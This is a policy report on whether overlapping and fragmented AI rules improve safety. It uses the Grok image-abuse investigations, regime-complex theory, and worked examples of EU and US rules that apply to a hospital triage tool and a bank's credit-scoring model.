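# How Overlapping and Fragmented AI Rules Affect Safety

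## What overlap, fragmentation and safety outcomes mean

Several kinds of rules apply to artificial intelligence (AI) at once. Some laws are specific to AI. Older laws cover an industry, such as banking or medical devices, or a kind of harm, such as the misuse of personal data, and they apply to AI because companies in those fields now use it. Developers of the most capable models have also made voluntary safety promises. Separate authorities oversee these rules, mostly without power over one another, so a single AI system can be subject to several authorities. People who study regulation disagree about whether this overlap makes anyone safer.

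Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs inside the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit a photograph of a real person to remove their clothes, and some did this with photographs of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse generated and spread on the platform.

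Three authorities opened cases within a month. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later began a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X had done enough to assess the risk of such images spreading and to take them down. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X submitted a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them, as the law requires for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, began investigating whether X and xAI used people's data lawfully in developing and running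 Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

Even so, Ofcom had no power over part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained on the day the ICO acted that the Online Safety Act covers services where users meet other users, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Act. Even when a chatbot is covered, an image it makes without a web search is generally regulated only if users can share it with each other on the service or if it is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate how an image spread on X, but not how the standalone Grok service had created it.

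### Regime complexes

Scholars call such an arrangement a regime complex, a concept from the study of treaties. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The paper examined the ownership of plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a seed or a cutting, and nobody owned the genes in it. During the twentieth century, states introduced property rights over both the "raw" material found in the wild and the "worked" products that breeders and drug companies derive from it.

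Raustiala and Victor count five international regimes that contributed to the change: a 1961 convention on breeders' rights in new plant varieties, two agreements under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with large gene banks, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Each has its own members and timetable, and an agreement in one forum does not override an agreement in another. If a company breeds a new crop from a wild plant, the convention on breeders' rights protects the company's claim to the variety, while the biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits with the country where the plant grew. Poorer countries wanted states to enforce that sharing, but industrialised countries preferred to leave it to the market.

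Inconsistencies of this sort collect at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints" between regimes. Negotiators can keep the rules within one regime reasonably coherent, but they can't do this across five, because different ministries attend different talks and nobody can reopen every agreement at once. So they write clauses that separate one agreement from related ones, or they choose wording broad enough to allow several readings and let practice settle the matter. Rules already in force also limit what the next negotiators can write. The trouble in the Grok case also lay at a joint, between a law about what people share and a machine that makes images without anyone sharing them.

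Orsini, Morin and Young later tightened the definition in a 2013 article in the journal *Global Governance*. A regime complex, they wrote, needs at least three international regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership, whose interactions the participants recognise as potentially problematic, even if they manage the problem well. This excludes a conflict between only two treaties, as well as institutions that coexist without interfering with one another. The second exclusion matters for AI, where it is easy to count every committee as part of the complex.

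From here on, this report defines the term more loosely, as a set of partly overlapping rules and institutions on one subject, with none in overall charge. Overlap means that two or more rules or authorities cover the same system, actor or risk. Fragmentation means that several bodies divide responsibility for a subject, whether or not their remits overlap. A government could fragment AI oversight without any overlap by giving each regulator a separate area. Such neat divisions probably make it easiest for a risk to fall outside every regulator's area.

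### What changes inside one legal order

The theory carries over only so far to national and EU rules because, unlike treaties, they have a parliament above them. A court can decide which of two clashing laws prevails, often by preferring the more specific or the later one. A higher level of government can displace the rules of a lower one, which lawyers call pre-emption. A legislature can also rewrite a regulator's remit. Ofcom pointed to that remedy when it said that any change to its powers was a matter for Government and Parliament.

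The law can also assign roles in advance when two authorities work on the same company. The Paypers reports in *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* that the Irish media regulator supports the Commission's Grok investigation because it is the national coordinator for Ireland, where X has its EU establishment.

But these powers are slow, and someone has to invoke them. Courts, for example, can't act until someone brings a case. In Britain, creating or requesting intimate images of a person without consent became an offence only on 6 February 2026, a month after Ofcom first contacted X. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, while the Commission's investigation of X was still open. In the meantime, regulators of equal rank, such as Ofcom and the ICO, have to cooperate by agreement because neither can give the other orders.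 Britain and the EU have no common superior, and a developer's voluntary promises fall outside the ranking of laws. So there is still a regime complex in the original sense across borders, but the rules within one jurisdiction are better described as a formal hierarchy whose powers someone has to invoke.

Another difference is that states choose which treaties to join, while a company that sells in a market answers to every authority with jurisdiction there at once. The company's choices are narrower: where to set up its headquarters, where to launch a product, and which voluntary commitments to sign.

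### Kinds of overlap and what can come of them

Rules are duplicative when they require the same thing. The Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act, for example, both require X to assess the risk that illegal images will spread on its platform. The second requirement is wasteful unless someone reviews the resulting assessment independently.

Complementary rules cover different parts of one risk. Ofcom looks at circulation and the ICO at the use of people's data, and neither could do the other's work under its own statute. Institutions can also make their rules fit together. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* gives the example of the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries started. Other instruments on identifying and managing risk can build on the framework, and it can connect to the transparency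 duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's general AI law. On this view, separate instruments can form a coherent system without becoming identical.

Rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking, or at least straining, the other. For example, a security rule that requires a developer to keep detailed logs of what users ask may conflict with a privacy rule that requires it to delete them. Many such conflicts stay latent for years. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that the effects of complexity on global governance depend on why the parties turn an overlap into an open conflict, and that scholars too often assume complexity is either good or bad. If that holds for companies and regulators as well as for states, a list of inconsistent clauses will be a poor predictor of harm on its own.

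Overlap and fragmentation can lead to four results, and a single case may show several of them.

Reinforcement is overlap that catches or prevents a harm that a single rule would have missed. The ICO's case would be an example if it forced a safeguard onto standalone Grok that Ofcom had no power to order. Opening a second investigation does not count as reinforcement unless it reduces the harm.

A gap is a risk that no rule covers, or that every authority leaves to another. Image creation by standalone Grok comes close, though the gap is more in Ofcom's remit than in British law as a whole. Possessing such images of children was already a crime, however they were made, and the ICO could pursue the misuse of personal data. But Britain had no online-safety regulator that could supervise the tool itself rather than the people using it.

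Forum shopping means choosing or moving to the least demanding authority, jurisdiction or commitment. Raustiala and Victor expected states to do this, and thought the extent would depend on how hard a forum is to enter, who belongs to it and how the subjects it covers are linked to other subjects. A developer would be forum shopping if it put its European headquarters in whichever country had the most lenient supervisor.

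Compliance theatre is activity that satisfies a rule on paper without lowering the risk the rule addresses. X's risk reports to the EU look like an example. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three published annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have read the law as not covering Grok. Vergnolle thinks that reading is wrong, since Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, but the Commission has not yet decided. If X is right, the omission reflects a gap in the law, and the remedy would be to clarify the law's scope rather than to review the reports more strictly.

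### How crowded the field is

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that political scientists had written more about the uses of AI than about the emerging structure of its global regulation. Around that time, three founders of OpenAI suggested a single agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted instead that several institutions would work within and across different functions.

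International AI governance seems to have developed without much order. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred international institutions that deal with AI. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, call this the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex. They report that the field has no hierarchy and that its institutions are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function. A related conference paper, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, describes a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and tracks AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

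The weak division of labour is the finding that matters most for safety. Many of the bodies probably do similar work, and having so many does not ensure that anyone does the rest. If a hundred bodies had divided the work between them, the main worry would be problems where one body's responsibilities meet another's.

They do not all overlap on safety, though. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen of the more prominent instruments and institutions by what each one emphasises. For each, they added up the weight given to sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted the weight given to rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, and a world AI organisation that China has proposed scored +2. Bodies that admit only members with shared values leaned towards rights and safety, while those open to any state put more emphasis on development. The scores rest on the researchers' own reading of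 public documents, and they did not formally test whether other coders would agree, but the spread is wide. Two institutions at opposite ends of it both "govern AI" but may address few of the same risks.

### Measuring safety

Some maps of AI governance count institutions, and others count documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted a way to sort over 950 AI governance documents by the risks, sectors and actors they cover. This can reveal risks that no document mentions, but not whether a document that mentions a risk has reduced it.

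A safety outcome is a change in harm or its likelihood, not documents filed or money spent. There are at least four ways to look for safety outcomes in AI, and each can mislead.

Incidents are the obvious measure, but comparing them requires a common definition and a measure of use, since a system with ten times the users will tend to have more accidents at the same level of safety. Reported incidents also tend to rise when a new reporting duty begins, because more people report. Recalls and withdrawals are easier to count but harder to interpret, because each one reflects both a hazard that reached the market and action by an authority or company. A year without recalls may mean that products were safe or that the regulator was inactive.

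Time to correction runs from the first warning to the point where the harm stops, and the end date is harder to determine. Within a month of Ofcom's first contact, X said it had put measures in place. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok. The time to correction is therefore a matter of weeks if it ends at the company's announcement, but at least five months if it ends when the images are gone.

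The number of hazards caught before release is the safety outcome most closely tied to overlap. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 hazards in a system and a second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found 5 that the first had missed, and if the developer fixes them, that number directly measures reinforcement. The same figures give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If the reviewers work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the expected total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. They found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. When both reviewers use the same test or trust the same supplier's data, they tend to find the same hazards and to have common blind spots, which are hazards that several checks all miss for the same reason. Their lists then overlap more, and the estimate is too low. These calculations require company records that few outsiders can see.

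Most published evidence therefore relies on proxies, some much closer to harm than others. One proxy is how quickly a platform reviews complaints. In Ofcom's dealings with X over hate and terror content, X's first quarterly report, in October 2026, showed that it was reviewing users' complaints faster, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal material. A change in conduct is better evidence. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that ten developers changed their data practices after the ICO's work with them, though it remains unclear how many people the changes protected. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, made a similar distinction before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, in *Oral evidence* (2026). Ofcom had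 spent a year and a half writing codes because it needed them to measure companies' responses, and Cheshire wanted the next phase to change behaviour, not just count fines.

Researchers have understandable reasons for measuring only cost or paperwork. Compliance departments know their hours and expenses and readily share them in surveys, and filings are often public. Accidents that don't happen leave no record, and the worst accidents are so rare that several years without one prove little. It is also hard to tell what caused a company to adopt a safety measure. X announced its measures while the press and authorities in more than one jurisdiction were scrutinizing it, and nobody outside the company can say whose pressure led to them, or whether one source of pressure would have been enough.

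A convincing test of how overlapping rules affect safety would need a place where one layer of rules was added or removed while the others stayed the same, with records of harm from before and after the change. These conditions are easier to find in banking, cybersecurity and product safety than in AI, where many rules are only a few years old.

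## Which rules apply to one AI system

Suppose a software vendor sells a tool for hospital emergency departments. A nurse enters a new patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the tool recommends how soon a doctor should see the patient. The vendor pays for access to a general-purpose model trained by a frontier developer, one of the few companies that make the most capable models. The vendor then adds its own instructions, medical data and tests. Its customers include a public hospital in the EU and a hospital in Colorado.

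The developer, the vendor and the hospitals owe different duties to different authorities. The vendor has the most duties, and it depends on the developer for facts it cannot find out alone.

### The AI Act and the tool

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first applies to an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The system is high-risk if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. The second applies to a system with a use listed in Annex III, such as scoring borrowers.

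Under the European Commission's draft, an emergency triage system is normally high-risk under Annex I if it qualifies as a medical device, and under Annex III if it does not. The vendor's tool uses vital signs to judge how sick someone is, so it is almost certainly a medical device. A simpler product that ordered the queue without any clinical assessment would probably not be one, but the Commission still counts it as high-risk. Having a nurse approve each recommendation does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that tools for managing appointments, identifying patients and transcribing emergency calls fall outside that category.

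The annex that covers a system affects both its compliance deadline and the assessments it needs. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 amendment to the Act, under which the Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028. The simpler tool must therefore comply eight months before the one that makes clinical judgements, but its vendor can assess compliance itself, while the maker of the clinical tool needs an outside body to do so. A public hospital must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it uses an Annex III system, but not before it uses one that is high-risk only through Annex I.

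One system can fall under both annexes. The amendment then requires the assessment procedure in the product law, but it does not expressly settle which date applies, so a cautious vendor would prepare for December 2027.

Once the duties start, the vendor must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight and keep the logs. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce these duties.

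For now, little of the Act applies to the tool. The vendor and the hospital must support AI literacy among their staff, and since August 2026 the provider of a system that talks directly to patients has had to make clear that the system is an AI. A tool already on the market when the high-risk duties start will be exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption rewards vendors for launching early and changing little, but few could rely on it for long because replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

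### The AI Act and the model

The developer's duties started earlier, on 2 August 2025. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of these duties. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, as the most capable ones do, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

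The AI Office does not supervise the vendor's tool. It would if the developer itself sold the simpler, non-device tool, because it has exclusive authority over most systems made by the same company as the model they use. But if the developer sold the clinical tool, a national authority would supervise it, because the amendment excludes Annex I products from the AI Office's exclusive authority. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, and Grok on X should be one of these systems.

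The vendor can measure how often its tool misjudges urgency, but it can't see what data the developer trained the model on, or predict when an update will change the model's behaviour. The amended Act therefore requires the vendor and the developer to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. Authorities can fine companies that fail to do this.

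Under a related clause, when a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is a large exception, since a developer could put such a statement in its terms of use. The duty to sign a written agreement has no matching exception, and it is unclear how the two clauses apply together when a vendor ignores the terms.

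### How device law and the AI Act fit together

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It requires the vendor to support its claims with clinical evidence, run a quality management system, monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. Before sale, the vendor must have the tool certified by a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that national authorities have approved to assess products. National device authorities then police the market.

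Much of this resembles the high-risk duties in the AI Act, and the EU has several ways of joining the two laws. The most basic is to divide Annex I into two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, which include medical devices, toys and lifts, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU is to write matching requirements into the product laws instead. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The triage vendor will therefore have to comply with two laws, while the maker of an AI-controlled factory machine will find nearly all its requirements in the machinery law.

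However, the vendor will not need two certificates, because the notified body that certifies the device also checks the AI Act's requirements in a combined conformity assessment. The vendor can reduce paperwork by putting both sets of controls into one quality system and one technical file. But OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to official advice on the two laws, stresses that the vendor must still cover both sets in full.

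This depends on having enough qualified assessors. Notified bodies for medical devices can assess AI systems under a temporary power, but they must apply for a separate AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices start. If many are late, vendors could be legally required to obtain an assessment when no assessor is available.

A presumption of conformity also saves work. If the vendor follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards for the AI Act are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, lists this delay in its recitals among the reasons the compliance burden was heavier than expected. A presumption can also carry over from one law to another. Until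 machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards will also benefit from the presumption under the machinery law.

The amendment went further by letting the Commission limit an AI Act duty where a Section A law already protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and duties this affects. Until then, the vendor can't know which of its duplicate duties will remain.

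### Patient data and cybersecurity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and continues to apply alongside the AI Act. The EU hospital decides why and how to use its patients' data, so it carries most of the responsibility. It needs a legal ground for processing health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection, and it must assess the privacy risks before using a tool like this one. The vendor must protect the data and follow the hospital's instructions, and so must the developer if patient data reaches its servers. Either company takes on fuller responsibility if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training AI models. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR.

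A public hospital using the simpler tool would have to write both a privacy assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment. Under the amendment, it can refer to the privacy assessment in the rights assessment or copy parts of it. This saves writing, but the hospital must still consider harms other than privacy.

The two laws come closest to conflict over testing for bias. To find out whether the tool underrates the urgency of one ethnic group's symptoms, the vendor may need to know patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR also specially protects. The amended AI Act allows the vendor to use this data in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The vendor must not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These rules settle the legal conflict, but a vendor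 that has deleted the data can't easily repeat the test after the developer updates the model.

The rules on logs conflict less severely. The AI Act generally requires the vendor and the hospital to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while the GDPR limits how long they may keep personal data. But the AI Act lets data protection law set a different period.

The vendor's two possible products also fall under different cybersecurity rules. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for years after sale, and market surveillance authorities enforce it. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, authorities must treat it as also meeting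 the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The vendor could use this provision for the simpler tool but not for the clinical one, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, whose own law already covers security.

The hospital has its own cybersecurity duties under NIS2, an EU directive on essential services. Larger hospitals must manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and report significant incidents to national authorities. NIS2 also covers medium-sized and large makers of medical devices, so a large enough vendor must secure its own organisation as well as its product. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline, so the date its rules take effect varies by country.

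### The same tool in Colorado

In the United States, the first question is whether the tool is legally a medical device. A 2016 law excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition. Broadly, to be excluded, the software must inform a health professional's decision rather than replace it, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model may have difficulty meeting the second condition, because the explanation it gives does not necessarily describe how it reached its answer.

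The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The earlier version treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, which would have included an emergency triage tool. The National Law Review found that the FDA had removed most of that language but left at least one passage that supports the same reading, perhaps by oversight. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA remains concerned about time-critical recommendations. The triage tool is probably still a device, but a vendor now has a stronger argument that it is not.

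If the tool is a device, the vendor will normally need the FDA's permission before selling it, and must run a quality system, address cybersecurity and report serious injuries. The American and European quality rules match closely, because since February 2026 the FDA's have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that European device makers also use. If the tool is exempt, the FDA does not review it before sale. Between these two cases, Cooley describes risk-scoring products, such as software that estimates a patient's chance of a cardiovascular event, for which the FDA intends not to enforce the device rules.

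Federal health-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, apply either way. They bind the hospital, and since September 2013 they have also directly bound companies that handle identifiable patient data for it. That includes the vendor, and the developer if such data reaches its servers. These organisations must limit how they use and disclose the data, keep it secure and report breaches. The Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department enforces the rules. HIPAA does not require anyone to check whether the tool's advice is right.

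Colorado's 2024 AI Act might have filled part of this gap. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments on companies that make or use high-risk AI systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops both requirements and keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

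Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists health care and lending among the areas covered. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes the duties on health care organisations as more targeted than before, but still advises them to review their AI tools. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The challenge was pending when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) appeared in May.

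So if the vendor's tool qualifies for the FDA's exemption, none of the American rules described here requires anyone to test its accuracy before a hospital uses it. A patient could still sue after a mistake, and a careful hospital would run its own tests.

### The developer's own commitments

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and apply safeguards before release. These promises mainly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and have little to do with whether a hospital tool ranks patients correctly. No authority can enforce a voluntary promise as such, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

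The developer's terms of use apply more directly to the triage tool. They can require a qualified professional to review medical output, or forbid some medical uses. The developer enforces the terms itself by cutting off access, and can change them whenever its contracts allow.

### A bank's credit-scoring model

In a second example, which also involves banking supervision, a European bank builds an AI model to score loan applicants. Credit scoring is in Annex III, and the amendment postponed the duties for it to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's draft excludes systems that only score companies or detect fraud, and those intended only for products such as premium credit cards and holiday loans.

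Supervisors already examine many such models under the Capital Requirements Regulation, which has applied since 2014. With its supervisor's approval, a bank can use its own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. A model that does only this is not high-risk under the AI Act. But the banking rules' "use test" also requires the bank to rely on the same estimates in running its business, including its lending, so it can hardly keep its capital model separate from its credit decisions.

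A European Commission draft tries to reconcile the two laws. Under the draft, if one system both calculates capital and scores applicants, the whole system is high-risk. If the bank has two systems and one feeds the other, only the scoring system is high-risk. The banking rules encourage the bank to use a shared model, while the AI Act gives it a reason to split the model in two. The bank can comply with both, but it may have to persuade the authority that enforces the AI Act that it really has two systems. The draft says providers and market surveillance authorities must judge this case by case.

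In other respects the two laws fit together better than those for the hospital tool. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the legal scholar Philipp Hacker to study how the AI Act interacts with other EU laws. Its summary singles out banks as a case where the Act already avoids duplication, because a bank that follows existing rules on its internal organisation is treated as meeting most of the Act's duty to run a quality management system. The national financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act against the bank too, so the bank does not have to deal with a separate AI authority.

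The GDPR also applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Such decisions are lawful only on limited grounds, and applicants can generally ask for a human to review them.

Since 17 January 2025 the bank has also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and put specific terms in contracts with technology suppliers. For banks, DORA replaces the corresponding NIS2 duties. European financial supervisors can also designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. If banks came to depend heavily on one developer's model, supervisors could use this power to examine that developer. European device regulators have no comparable power over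 the developer behind the triage tool.

### The layers side by side

In the last column of the table, "Same" marks rules that require the same thing as another layer, "Conflict" marks rules that work against each other, and "Nothing" means that no rule in the table applies or that the layer does not cover a risk.

| Layer | Who must act | Main duties | Who enforces | Applies from | Meeting with other layers |
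|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose model | Developer | Documentation; testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | Nothing: no required test of the model in triage |
| AI Act: triage tool that is a device | Vendor, hospital | Risk management, data quality, logs, oversight; outside assessment | National authority | 2 August 2028, possibly 2 December 2027 | Same: risk and quality systems in device law |
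| AI Act: triage tool that is not a device | Vendor, hospital | As above, but the vendor assesses itself; rights assessment by public hospitals | National authority | 2 December 2027 | Nothing: no required safety assessment before that date |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Vendor | Clinical evidence, certification, monitoring | National device authority; notified body certifies | 26 May 2021 | Same: AI Act. Nothing: no direct oversight of the developer |
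| GDPR | Hospital, vendor, sometimes developer | Lawful use and protection of patient data; privacy assessment | Data protection authority | 25 May 2018 | Same: part of the rights assessment. Conflict: bias tests and logs, eased by exceptions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendor of the non-device tool | Secure design, fixing vulnerabilities | Market surveillance authority | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 | Same: AI Act cybersecurity, which it can satisfy. Nothing: medical devices |
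| NIS2 | Larger hospitals and device makers | Managing cyber risk, reporting incidents | National cybersecurity authority | National laws due 17 October 2024 | Same: supplier security overlaps with product security |
| US device law | Vendor | FDA permission, quality system, injury reports | FDA | In force; guidance of January 2026 | Same: EU quality standard. Nothing: exempt software |
| HIPAA | Hospital, vendor, sometimes developer | Privacy and security of patient data | Office for Civil Rights | In force; directly on vendors since September 2013 | Same: security duties for devices. Nothing: accuracy |
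| Colorado's 2026 law | Vendor, hospital; also lenders | Disclosure, records | Attorney general | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Nothing: no annual impact assessment |
| Developer's commitments | Developer | Tests and safeguards against catastrophic risks | The developer, unless a law adopts them | Set by the developer | Same: AI Act testing for systemic risk. Nothing: triage errors |
| AI Act: credit scoring | Bank | High-risk duties, rights assessment | Financial supervisor | 2 December 2027 | Same: internal organisation, which banking rules can satisfy |
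| Capital Requirements Regulation | Bank | Approval and real use of capital models | Banking supervisor | 1 January 2014 | Conflict: favours a shared model, while the AI Act favours two |
| DORA | Bank, critical technology suppliers | Technology risk, testing, supplier contracts | Financial supervisors | 17 January 2025 | Same: NIS2, which it displaces for banks |

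## The case for several regulators checking the same risk

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in a 1969 article in *Public Administration Review* that duplication in government can work like spare parts in a machine, so removing it may leave the system unable to keep running when one part fails. His warning applies to duplicate duties such as the risk and quality requirements that the triage tool's vendor faces under both device law and the AI Act, which a government looking for savings would probably merge first.

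### Spare parts in government

Landau's article opens with a plane that developed a rudder problem soon after take-off. The pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau called an airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained both its reliability and its adaptability. The pilot apparently had no spare rudder, but could steer with parts designed mainly for other purposes. Similarly, the ICO used data-protection law to investigate Grok, which the law Ofcom enforces only partly covered.

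Public agencies make mistakes, lose staff and come under political pressure, and no reform will make any of them infallible. Lofgren (2022), in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, asks whether individually unreliable units can form a system "with any arbitrarily high reliability". In engineering they can, if the units fail independently. Jonathan Bendor, who also wrote about redundancy in government, used the example of a car with two separate brake circuits (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*). If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third independent circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Most of the dispute about overlapping regulators is over whether their failures are independent too.

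### Many centres of authority

A related argument comes from political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how people share resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In *Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), she described a system as polycentric if citizens can organise several governing authorities at different scales, each with considerable independence to make and enforce rules in its own area.

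Ostrom argues that people know little in advance about which rules will work. If a situation has seven components and there are five possible rule changes for each, there are 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations to analyse. Every new rule is therefore an experiment that may well fail. A single authority tends to run the experiment on its whole territory at once, so one false assumption can lead to "a very large disaster". When many authorities try different rules, a mistake by one leaves the rest intact, and the others can copy what succeeds. Larger authorities can also help when smaller ones fail, and vice versa.

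In the Maine lobster fishery, groups of fishermen controlled who could set traps near each harbour, while the state protected the breeding stock. Stocks were very low in the late 1920s, and many of the groups struggled to enforce their rules. The state backed them up, partly by threatening to close the fishery, and by the late 1930s stocks had recovered. This evidence comes from fishing, not AI, and Ostrom chose the case as an example of success. Ostrom also described how decentralised systems fail: some groups never organise, local elites take control of others, and neighbouring groups fight over territory.

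Climate policy provides weaker support for polycentric governance. In *Governing Climate Change*, Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018) found that cities, companies and states had built a polycentric system around the UN climate treaty, but thought "the jury is still out" on whether it could greatly speed up emissions cuts. According to polycentric theory, local efforts work best under shared rules that set goals and settle conflicts. Jordan and colleagues found few enforceable rules of this kind in climate policy.

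Writers on AI have made both arguments. Shackelford and Dockery (2019), in *Governing AI*, were among the first to apply polycentric governance to AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of international institutions to compare a central AI body with a decentralised regime complex. They argued that a central body puts many issues "in a single basket", so its failure is likely to be more severe, and that an ineffective one that survives can block better efforts. A regime complex, they argued, would fail in the same way only if all its institutions broke down or stopped adapting at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) credited overlapping jurisdictions with "resilience through redundancy". *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warned against concentrating oversight in "a single fragile layer" and proposed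 dividing it among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and the public.

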